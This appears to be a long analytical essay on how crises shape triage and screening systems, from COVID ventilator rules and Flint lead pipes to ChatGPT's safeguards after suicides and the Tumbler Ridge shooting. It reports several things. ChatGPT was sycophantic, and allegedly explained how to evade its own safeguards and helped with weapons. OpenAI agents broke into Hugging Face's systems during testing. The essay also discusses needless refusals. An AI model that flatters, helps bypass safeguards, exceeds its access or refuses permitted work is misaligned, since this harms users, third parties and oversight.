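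Nobody seems to have chosen this omission. The Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020) reported that Stanford's chief medical officer told residents their low priority was "not the intent at all". The claim is plausible, because a hospital gains nothing from infected residents. The residents knew at once who had been passed over and could protest outside the building. Stanford revised the plan within days and set up a committee to consider all its staff. People whom a triage score wrongly ranks low are much less able to protest, since they are critically ill and unlikely to learn their score.

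### A disputed principle and some overlooked harms

Crisis standards can put one aim first without being narrow. Emanuel and colleagues considered four values: getting the most benefit from scarce resources, treating people equally, rewarding people who help others, and giving priority to the worst off. They put benefit first and explained where each of the others should apply. They ranked saving lives above saving years of life, and excluded judgements about patients' future quality of life. This ranking doesn't serve a hospital's own interests.

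There is also a good argument that patients themselves would choose the first rule. Someone equally likely to be Ana, Ben or Carla would have a 27% chance of getting the ventilator and surviving under that rule, compared with 22% under the lottery. But people aren't equally likely to be each of them. Someone who already knows that a disability will lower their priority gains nothing from the higher average, and would reasonably prefer the lottery's one chance in three.

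The recommendation to give health workers priority for ventilators as well as vaccines is the most open to suspicion, since medical staff wrote much of the advice. The usual justification is that health workers can go back to saving others. Emanuel and colleagues admit that a worker who has needed a ventilator may not recover in time to do so, and rely instead on the risks that such workers have accepted and the need to discourage absenteeism. These are respectable reasons, but they would also apply to bus drivers and care home staff.

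Disability advocates make two objections to prioritising patients by long-term survival. The Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Amidst Nationwide COVID-19 Surge* argues that estimates of long-term survival are "fraught with speculation" and stereotypes about disabled people's lives. The other objection is that people have equal worth, so a hospital shouldn't prefer Carla to Ben for having more years ahead of her. Better evidence could in principle meet the first objection but not the second, which applies even if the hospital has estimated those years perfectly.

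The racial error in SOFA and the points for slurred speech are a different kind of problem, because nobody defends them. With them, the standards exclude people who were likely to survive, which defeats the standards' aim. Supporters of saving the most lives and supporters of equal access can agree to fix them.

Patients who never reach the queue are harder to classify. Hospitals postponed many operations in 2020 to free beds and staff. A ranking of people who need ventilators can't include someone at home whose cancer surgery is late. Suppose a hospital frees one intensive care bed by postponing 50 operations, and each delay raises the patient's chance of dying by one percentage point. The delays would cause an expected 0.5 deaths, as many as giving Carla the bed would prevent. Emanuel and colleagues say that the same principles should apply to patients with and without COVID, which protects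 someone who arrives with a heart attack but not someone whose hospital has told them to stay at home. The standards come closest to narrowing here, because the triage score doesn't include the harm of delay, though hospitals may have weighed it when they decided what to postpone.

Ranking hospital patients fairly can also leave unfairness outside the hospital uncorrected. Miller and colleagues note that Black communities are likely to have a greater need for intensive care. One proposal is to reserve some beds or ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each group.

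### Revisions up to 2026

In 2024 HHS issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. In its commentary on the rule, HHS applies it to crisis standards and largely extends the terms of the Tennessee and Utah agreements to the rest of the country. HHS adds that hospitals may have to allow some patients with disabilities a longer ventilator trial because they respond more slowly.

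The commentary also warns that giving disabled patients lower priority because they may need more resources can be unlawful. This restriction protects them from guesses about how long they will need a ventilator, but it can conflict with saving the most lives, because a ventilator that one patient needs for 30 days could serve three others for 10 days each.

Whether triage scores should include age is still disputed. Many states removed it from their standards after guidance from the civil-rights office, but Hermsen and colleagues argue for restoring it as a predictor of short-term survival. Since SOFA barely distinguishes the risks of young and old patients, ignoring age could lead to many more deaths. But their score adds 2.6 points for every decade of life, which would put most old people behind most young ones regardless of individual health. Adding age would also do little to correct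 SOFA's overestimate of deaths among Black patients. In the hospitals used for testing, SOFA predicted that 13.6% of Black patients' episodes would end in death, and adding age lowered this only to 13.4%, when the true figure was 12.0%.

Researchers have meanwhile revised SOFA. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) found that SOFA-2's predictions were about equally reliable across recorded racial groups. But the score predicted too few deaths among the 14% of patients whose race the hospital had not recorded. These patients died at nearly twice the overall rate.

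## Chatbot safeguards after suicides and a school shooting

Unlike hospital staff, who can examine the patients they rank, a company that runs a chatbot usually knows its users only by what they type. It has to guess from that who is writing a thriller, who is venting and who is about to hurt somebody. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has changed how it makes these guesses and how it acts on them several times since August 2025, sometimes after lawsuits over suicides and sometimes after a mass shooting in Canada. Keeping a suicidal user talking may help, because that user is the person the safeguard is meant to protect, whereas a user who plans an attack endangers people who may never have used the product.

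### What a company can change

After an incident, a company can retrain the chatbot or change the systems around it. To train the model on when to refuse, people write or grade replies to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate the replies they preferred. If they penalise dangerous answers far more than useless ones, the model will refuse more requests, including some harmless ones. A classifier is a separate program that scores a message or conversation for signs of danger. If the score is high, the system may pass the conversation to another model that handles difficult cases better, which is called routing, or to a human reviewer.

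| Change | What it does | Part of the objective it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Training on refusals | The chatbot declines, or answers in less detail | The error costs of a harmful answer and a needless refusal |
| Classifiers | Software looks for signs of danger | The target and the threshold |
| Routing | A different model takes over | The action after a flag |
| Age estimation | Software guesses who is under 18 and applies stricter rules to them | The people covered, and the error costs for them |
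| Human review | Staff dismiss a flag, ban the user or investigate further | A second threshold, which people apply |
| Referral to police or family | The company tells someone outside | The action, and so the harm a false alarm does |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated tools flag an account and trained staff read the surrounding conversation. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. The company tells the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If parents have linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI may notify them of possible acute distress, but they can't read the conversations.

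The company therefore has at least two thresholds, one for banning a user and one for calling the police. A police referral, like a flying ban, calls for stronger evidence than an account ban because it may bring armed officers to the user's door, whereas a banned user loses an account and can appeal. In 2025 one account in British Columbia met the threshold for a ban but not for a referral.

### The account OpenAI banned

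In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,700 people. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by CKOM, a Canadian radio station. Tech Newsday's *Canada ‘disappointed’ as OpenAI fails to offer new safety protocols* reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They concluded that the posts did not show "credible or imminent planning". OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

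On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils, an educational assistant and herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had already arranged to meet provincial officials the next day, 11 February, and its staff did not mention the account at that meeting. The company says it asked the FBI to contact the RCMP that same day, once it learned the suspect's name from the media. The public learned about the ban later that month, and federal ministers summoned the company to Ottawa.

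O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. The letter shows that detection had worked, since the software found the account and people read it. The failure came at the second threshold, which governed referral to the police. OpenAI had since made its referral criteria "more flexible", because a user might be about to commit violence without discussing the target, the means and the timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account to the police under the new criteria.

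If half of all would-be attackers never mention a date, the old criteria, which required one, would miss half of them however carefully reviewers read. But people who write violent fiction, or who fantasise about revenge and never act on it, don't mention dates either, so dropping the requirement will flag more of them as well as more attackers.

It is unclear whether OpenAI loosened its criteria because of the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago". *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting on 10 February, the shooting didn't cause them, although an earlier incident might have. In that case, OpenAI also had not applied the new criteria to its old bans, or it would have found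 this account. American agencies did reopen old records after the attempted airliner bombing of 2009. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to do much the same with every message it had flagged in the past year.

Other changes more clearly followed the shooting. In the letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. It later agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in the office that assesses threats, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

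OpenAI also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which the company found only after her name became public. A ban mainly serves to keep the company's product from contributing to an attack. It does little to prevent the attack, and the company may no longer be able to monitor the user. In this respect, the old policy of banning users without telling anyone addressed the risk to the company better than the risk to the public.

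### Whether a call would have helped

On 21 September 2026 British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible. The Republic reported that Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with the police, so an officer who heard about the chats might have connected them to that history. But those contacts had not been enough to stop her, and more than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting.

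Outsiders can't easily judge how alarming the chats were because, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Journalists have since obtained some of them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a finding that the chatbot had explained how to get round its own safeguards. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered further allegations that the chatbot had given practical help with weapons. If these reports are right, the safeguards had failed before anyone considered a referral, because the chatbot should have refused to help.

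The province makes eight claims under California law, and the central one is that OpenAI had a duty to warn. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. California's courts have held since the 1970s that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person a patient threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and has perhaps a few dozen others, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. Seven families of people killed or injured in the shooting have also sued, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026).

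### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. There is no published figure for Canada or for how many referrals proved unfounded. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page does give exact figures for related activity in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation.

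With at least 200 million users, 200 referrals would be no more than about one per million users in a quarter. This suggests that the company still refers very few people, but not whether it refers the right ones. Individual cases point in different directions:

- In Florida, OpenAI reported a man who had told ChatGPT he would shoot his ex-girlfriend and who was already harassing her. He had bought guns. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.
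- In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and barred him from approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation.
- In another Florida case, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported a woman who had written that she would attack a sheriff's office. She had been using Claude as a diary, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). She faces a felony charge, Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reported.
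- In South Korea, police visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat with Claude. They found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

The referral in the first case seems to have saved a life. OpenAI cited the Brazilian case and one other as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots, but no court has yet ruled on what the man intended. Finding no weapons in South Korea doesn't prove that the referral there was a mistake, since a threat can be serious before anyone has bought a weapon.

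The right threshold for referring a user to the police depends heavily on what the police then do. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an attack would kill eight people, each life is worth $10 million, and a referral gives the police a one in ten chance of stopping it. Referring a real attacker then prevents an expected $8 million of harm. If officers only visit and ask questions, at a cost of $5,000 to an innocent user, a referral is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about one in 1,600. If they lock an innocent user up for weeks, at a cost of $100,000, the chance must exceed about one in 80. OpenAI sets the threshold but has little control over what the police do.

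Canadian officials mostly want AI companies to report more to the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national minimum standard because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Huey, an expert interviewed by Global News, said the police depend heavily on companies whose interest is protecting their business, and that clearer national rules may be needed. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting, but have published no assessment of the referrals they receive from AI companies.

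In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a law professor, argues against a broad duty to report. Geist thinks it would harm privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and would rather require them to disclose how they handle such cases. Duties to report could also stop people from confiding in chatbots, though nobody can count how many. Someone with violent thoughts may keep them private after learning that a diary entry can lead to an arrest, and a chatbot then has no chance to calm the person down or suggest help.

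Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken privacy laws. Their findings concerned matters such as collecting personal data without consent, so they don't settle how readily a company should report a user.

### The suicide lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. In November families and users filed seven more lawsuits in California, four of them over suicides. OpenAI disputes the allegations. It said in its reply to the Raine family that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

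Even if that count is right, it is a poor measure of whether the chatbot protected him, because a system can mention a helpline in every reply and still do harm with the rest of each reply. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which lonely users are likely to have. It also said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

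Over the next few weeks, OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before they reply, and introduced parental controls. Altman also announced a system to estimate users' ages. It would treat users as children when their age was unclear, and some adults would have to show identification. Altman conceded that this compromised adults' privacy but thought the tradeoff worthwhile.

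In October 2025 Altman wrote in a post that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said that OpenAI now had better tools and would relax the restrictions in most cases. This is evidence against the claim that a crisis makes a company forget the people its safeguards inconvenience, because OpenAI acknowledged them within two months. But the post didn't measure how much these users were affected, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to consider them, since they were paying customers or might become so.

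OpenAI has continued to tighten its rules for teenagers. It published new behaviour rules for under-18s in December 2025, according to Curry's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (2025). In August 2026 it launched a separate version for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* states that the software automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in this version. The teen version suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours and lets families set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

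On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced restrictions that also affect adults. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A historian or a survivor will therefore get the same limited answer as a would-be imitator. Much of the information is available elsewhere, which makes the restriction less effective but also less of a burden on the historian. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation if the user is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the accounts of users who do so repeatedly.

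By late 2026, OpenAI had promised adults more freedom in general but was giving them less on violence. Teenagers faced tighter limits both in general and on violence.

### What tests of chatbots have found

Suicidal conversations, unlike school shootings, are common enough to study directly. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The company tested its models on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and judged that an updated version of GPT-5 met its standard in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote that standard and chose the conversations, and the clinicians who helped it often disagreed about which replies were acceptable.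 The test assessed only the models' replies and did not measure what happened to users.

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain et al., 2025), an independent study, examined both kinds of error. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 clinicians to rate how risky it would be to answer each one. They put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions, such as requests for statistics, and none of the three directly answered the most dangerous ones. For questions between these extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among levels of risk. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to give a direct answer.

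Questions of intermediate risk matter most for setting a refusal threshold. If a chatbot can't tell a fairly safe question from a fairly risky one, making it more cautious will prevent some harmful answers but also deny some people ordinary answers they needed. A better classifier could reduce both errors, as matching dates of birth did for airline screening. The study tested single questions in 2025, so it can't show how newer models behave in conversations that last for weeks.

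Chatbots also refuse too many requests on other subjects. *FalseReject* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 language models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and found that needless refusals were still a problem even for leading models. These tests count refusals but don't measure the harm they cause. Someone who can't get help with a crime novel loses a few minutes, but a nurse who asks about a dangerous dose may need the answer at once.

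Tighter rules don't guarantee that teenagers are safe. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The restrictions can therefore burden users who don't need protection and still fail to protect some of the users who need it.

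Age estimation makes that burden hard to avoid. Suppose one user in ten is a teenager, and the software recognises 90% of teenagers but wrongly classes 5% of adults as under 18. The teen version would have one adult for every two teenagers. Those adults can prove their age to Persona, a verification company. OpenAI did not say in its October announcement how many users its software misclassifies.

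### Who gains and who pays

A better reply or a message to a parent helps a user in danger, but a blunter safeguard may harm them. Ending a conversation with someone who is fixating on violence prevents ChatGPT from saying anything further that a lawyer could quote, but it may not calm the user. OpenAI had promised in its February letter to emphasise de-escalation, which ChatGPT can't attempt once it has ended the conversation.

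Third parties, such as the pupils in Tumbler Ridge, have the most to lose when a safeguard misses a threat, and they have no say in the product's settings. Ordinary users each bear a small burden of refusals, age checks and the knowledge that a stranger might read what they type. Teenagers also lose something when the limits are too tight. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* reports that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The company profits from that use, but teenagers benefit from it too.

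Companies wrongly report few people, but those people can lose their liberty, their job or contact with their children, and they are the group least able to make the company change. Ordinary users can complain to OpenAI or switch to a rival when ChatGPT refuses too much, which may be why Altman promised to relax the restrictions so quickly, but a farmer in custody in Brazil has no such influence. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and the suicides all concern failures to intervene, and a win for British Columbia would make those failures even more expensive.

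Competition therefore gives OpenAI a reason to limit needless refusals, but OpenAI has much less reason to limit needless referrals. If narrowing occurs in these safeguards, it is most likely in the referral threshold. The evidence so far is only suggestive, because 200 referrals a quarter is a small number and nobody outside the company knows how many were mistaken. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the figures that would settle this.

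### Whether the earlier objective was the narrow one

Critics of OpenAI argue instead that the company put engagement first until the incidents forced it to consider other harms. In April 2025, before any of these lawsuits, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval may learn to agree with a user who is in despair.

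The Raine family later also alleged that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that in 2024 the company instructed it not to "change or quit the conversation". The family sees this as a decision to keep users engaged. The instruction could also protect users, because abandoning a suicidal person in the middle of a conversation could be cruel and dangerous. The wording doesn't make clear which purpose OpenAI had in mind.

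Some of the later changes fit the critics' account well. Break reminders and hours when ChatGPT is unavailable reduce the time teenagers spend on it, which a company interested only in engagement would not want. These changes mean that the objective now includes a harm it had neglected, but they don't show that OpenAI now cares about teenagers for their own sake, because a company worried about lawsuits might want them too.

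The critics seem largely right that the incidents broadened the objective for replies to people in distress. The change to police referrals was different, because the earlier criteria already weighed users' privacy against the danger to others. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the threshold for referral high to retain customers, since it banned the Tumbler Ridge account. The company has since given more weight to the danger to others, but it has not shown how it now weighs users' privacy.

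### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI has also changed how it trains its models because of an incident that involved no users. In July 2026, it was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls OpenAI has since adopted. Its most advanced models now train without live access to the internet, and staff can halt them quickly from a central system. The company reviews the evidence that a model is safe before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A second incident also contributed to these changes. OpenAI paused some of its training in September after another model gained limited access to the internet.

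These controls mostly restrict what a model can access while it trains, rather than what the training rewards. They protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, but OpenAI bears much of the burden through slower research, so it has a reason not to overdo them.

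## Whether the crisis itself causes the narrowing, and how long it lasts

Most of the systems examined so far followed a crisis, so they can't show whether the crisis caused their faults. An agency can also write a narrow objective without a crisis. Testing the causal claim requires checking, for each case, both whether there was a crisis and whether the objective was narrow.

| | Narrow objective | Broader objective |
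|---|---|---|
| After a crisis | The Dutch crackdown on benefit fraud from 2013 | The search for lead pipes in Flint, Michigan; pandemic cash aid in Togo |
| Without a crisis | An American health-care tool that predicted cost instead of illness | Few documented cases |

If crises were the only cause of narrowing and always produced it, every case would fall in the top left or bottom right.

### Lead pipes in Flint

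In April 2014 a state-appointed manager with orders to cut costs switched Flint's water supply to the local river. Officials failed to treat the water to prevent corrosion, and lead leached from the pipes into the water in people's homes. By January 2016 this was international news, and governments eventually provided more than $125 million to replace the pipes that connect homes to the mains. But nobody knew which of these pipes were lead. The city's records, which included more than 100,000 handwritten index cards from a basement, were often wrong.

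*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model for replacing as many hazardous pipes as possible on a fixed budget. The model estimated the probability that each home had a hazardous pipe, mainly from the home's age, value and location. Crews then inspected a selection of homes, including many whose estimates were uncertain, and the results improved the next round of estimates. In principle, replacement crews would go wherever the probability was highest, but politics and logistics gave the model less influence over replacements than over inspections.

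The calculation included the cost of false alarms from the start. Digging up a safe copper pipe wasted about $2,500, half the price of a replacement. If 770 of 1,000 homes need new pipes, digging at all 1,000 and replacing the hazardous pipes costs $4.425 million, or $5,747 per replacement. Inspecting every home first, at $250 each, lowers the total to $4.1 million, or $5,325 per replacement.

Both kinds of error harmed residents, because a missed lead pipe stayed in a family's home and a needless dig used up money that could have replaced another family's pipe. The programme's managers also gave priority to homes with small children or elderly people. The objective was fairly broad, even though the programme followed one of the worst American public health scandals in decades.

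In 2018 a new contractor, AECOM, took over and stopped using the model. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews checked 8,833 homes in 2017 and replaced pipes at 70% of them, while AECOM had explored 10,531 properties by mid-December 2018 and found pipes to replace at 15%. Michigan Public reported a similar fall, from over 80% to 15%, but that figure came from the model's designers.

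Some of the fall was inevitable, because the earlier crews had worked where lead was most concentrated and the city had fewer hazardous pipes than first estimated. A comparison within 2018 is more convincing. From January to August, AECOM dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, and found it at 156. In the Second Ward, it dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46.

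The mayor, Karen Weaver, had asked for digs in every ward and then at every house on selected blocks. AECOM's project manager said that the administration "did not want to have to explain to a councilperson" why a district had no work. Institutional risk led officials to depart from the model, so the people most likely to have lead pipes waited longer. Weaver also had a better reason, which was that residents, after what had happened to their water, were unlikely to trust a computer's prediction that their pipes were safe.

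CBS News reported that the city eventually had to check every pipe, and that the earlier focus on homes with known lead lines had stopped crews from working through neighbourhoods systematically. If crews were always going to dig everywhere, the model could only improve the order of the digging, which still matters because it could spare a child another year of drinking from a lead pipe.

### Cash by phone in Togo

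When COVID-19 reached Togo in 2020, lockdowns stopped many people from working. More than half the population already lived below the poverty line, and the government had no register of who was poor. It began paying cash to informal workers around the capital through a programme called Novissi. For a later phase in the country's 100 poorest cantons, or small districts, it used a model that estimated people's poverty from their phone use.

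Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to design this phase and then evaluated it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They surveyed 8,915 people by phone, estimated how poor each one was, and used the results to train the model to estimate other people's poverty from their phone records. The programme could afford to pay 29% of people in these areas. The model missed 53% of the poorest 29%, whereas the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59% and 78%.

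When the number of payments is fixed, the two kinds of error rise and fall together. If there is money for 29 people in every 100, each payment to someone better off is one that a poorer person doesn't get. The government therefore couldn't reduce misses by lowering the threshold and ignoring false alarms. Flint's budget had a similar effect, and these limits may be the main reason neither crisis produced a narrow objective. An agency that flags suspects has no such limit, because it can nearly always flag one more.

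Togo's programme lost more people before the model made any decision than through the model's errors. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. If these steps were independent of each other and of the model's errors, even a perfect model would have reached only 29% of the poorest people, and the real one reached about 14%. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they tested only households with phone records, so the finding doesn't cover people without phones. The government had chosen phones partly to avoid spreading the virus through face-to-face contact, so the crisis did lead to some people being left out, though not in order to protect the government.

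### A narrow objective in ordinary times

American health systems use commercial software to decide which patients need extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used tool that predicted the cost of a patient's care and used it as a measure of need. Because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

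Better predictions of cost would not have solved the problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and sees a doctor less often. That patient's care costs $8,000 a year, while the other's costs $12,000. If the programme takes everyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000, it will turn away the patient who already gets less care, even if the predictions are perfect.

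This tool was a routine commercial product, not a response to a disaster. It is debatable whether its objective was narrow or merely mistaken, because cost matters most to whoever pays the bills, but the manufacturer was willing to change it. According to Chicago Booth, the company confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. An owner with a strong interest in the old target would probably have resisted. The tool gave Black patients' illnesses too little weight simply because cost data are easy to get. Designers can also choose a target for convenience after a crisis, and critics may then blame the crisis. Similarly, the California utilities had neglected a duty to weigh the harm of shutoffs, and that duty predated their worst fires by years.

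A broader survey suggests that poorly chosen targets are very common. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) searched 387 articles, reports and web pages for tools that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then make decisions about them. They found 47 candidates and studied eight that had serious consequences, were widely used and were documented well enough to examine in detail. These included the Allegheny screening tool, the health-cost tool, a bail-risk score and software for hiring. In all eight, they found at least partial evidence that the model predicted something different from what its developers wanted to predict.

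Few of the eight tools seem to have followed a crisis, so a tool can have a poor target without one. The most likely exception is Facebook's suicide-prediction tool, which the company expanded in 2017 after several people had broadcast their suicides on its live video service. But the survey doesn't show whether crises make targets worse. Wang and colleagues say a target will always differ somewhat from the real goal, because developers can rarely observe exactly what they care about. If every tool has this flaw, a crisis can't make it more common, only more severe, and the survey did not measure severity. A poor target also isn't always narrow in the sense of serving one party's risk.

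### The Dutch fraud scare

The childcare benefits affair, which brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021, is the best case for blaming the narrowing on a scare, because the crackdown followed the 2013 scandal over a gang that used Bulgarian migrants to claim benefits. *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, describes how the tax authority set up an anti-fraud team in 2013 under pressure from politicians and the public. The team assumed that 80% of the people it dealt with were dishonest. In its best-known investigation, of a childminding agency, the authority unlawfully stopped payments to whole groups of parents and eventually found no fraud.

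Even if the 80% figure had been right, the team would have punished one innocent family for every four guilty ones. By the threshold formula, that trade-off makes sense only if cutting off an honest family is less than four times as bad as paying a dishonest one. The authority sometimes demanded around €30,000 for a single year and could go back five years.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, and a later review found 94% of those judgements unjustified. Some failed the review because officials had not properly recorded a reason, so the figure doesn't show that 94% of the people were honest. But without recorded reasons, the authority had no way to find out how often it was wrong.

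Much of the harshness was older than the scare. The authority made parents who could not document all their costs repay the whole year's allowance, based on its reading of a 2005 law. The government's legal advisers had warned against passing that law without a hardship clause. The Venice Commission places the risk model, which treated foreign citizenship as one sign of possible fraud, in a computer system introduced in 2011, but Wang and colleagues date the model to 2013. If the earlier date is right, the scare can't have prompted the model.

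The gang had also claimed housing and healthcare benefits, not childcare allowances. The scare seems mainly to have led officials to enforce harsh existing rules much more strictly, including against parents who had no connection with the fraud. That effect was still serious, but to prevent it, officials would have needed to fix the rules before 2013.

### Which cases get investigated

These cases are not a random sample, so counting them can't show how often crises narrow objectives. Parliaments and journalists investigate disasters and seldom look into systems that treat people well.

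This can make crises and narrowing appear linked when they are not. Suppose there are 100 crisis-prompted systems and 100 ordinary ones, and 20 in each group have narrow objectives. A failure that follows a famous tragedy makes a better story, so reporters investigate 10 of the narrow crisis-prompted systems but only 2 of the narrow ordinary ones. They also write about 2 well-designed systems from each group. Readers would then see narrow objectives in 10 of 12 crisis-prompted systems (83%) and 2 of 4 ordinary ones (50%), although the true rate is 20% in both groups.

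The counterexamples have the opposite bias. People who helped build the Flint and Togo systems wrote the main papers on them, and people are more likely to publish an account of their own project if it went well, so a similar project that failed might have left no paper. The Flint work also led to a company, BlueConduit, which offers the method to other cities, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*. None of this makes the papers' figures wrong, and Aiken and colleagues openly reported a 53% miss rate.

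### Child removals before and after publicised deaths

A better test would record an agency's threshold before and after a tragedy and compare the change with that of similar agencies that had no tragedy at the time. The No Fly List, for example, grew rapidly after the attempted bombing of 2009, but there is no comparison group for it, so we cannot tell how much it would have grown anyway.

Heath (2023), in *Government Reactions to Tragedy*, searched the archives of 108 local American newspapers from 1999 to 2019 and found 60 occasions when coverage of children's deaths from maltreatment rose far above its usual level. For each one, Heath compared removals of children from their homes by child protection agencies in that state or county with removals in places that had no such coverage, over the two years before and after. The data covered about 82% of American children under ten.

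After a highly publicised death, the rate at which agencies removed children from home for the first time rose by 19% and stayed high for at least two years. The size of the increase depended on how much coverage the death received. The table lists coverage levels as standard deviations above the local average.

| News coverage of the death | Change in removals over two years |
|---|---|
| More than 4 above average | +20.7% |
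| 3 to 4 above average | +14.1% |
| 1 to 2 above average | +6.6%, possibly due to chance |
| At least 3 above, with a story in the first five pages | +23.1% |
| At least 3 above, with no story in the first five pages | +5.7%, possibly due to chance |

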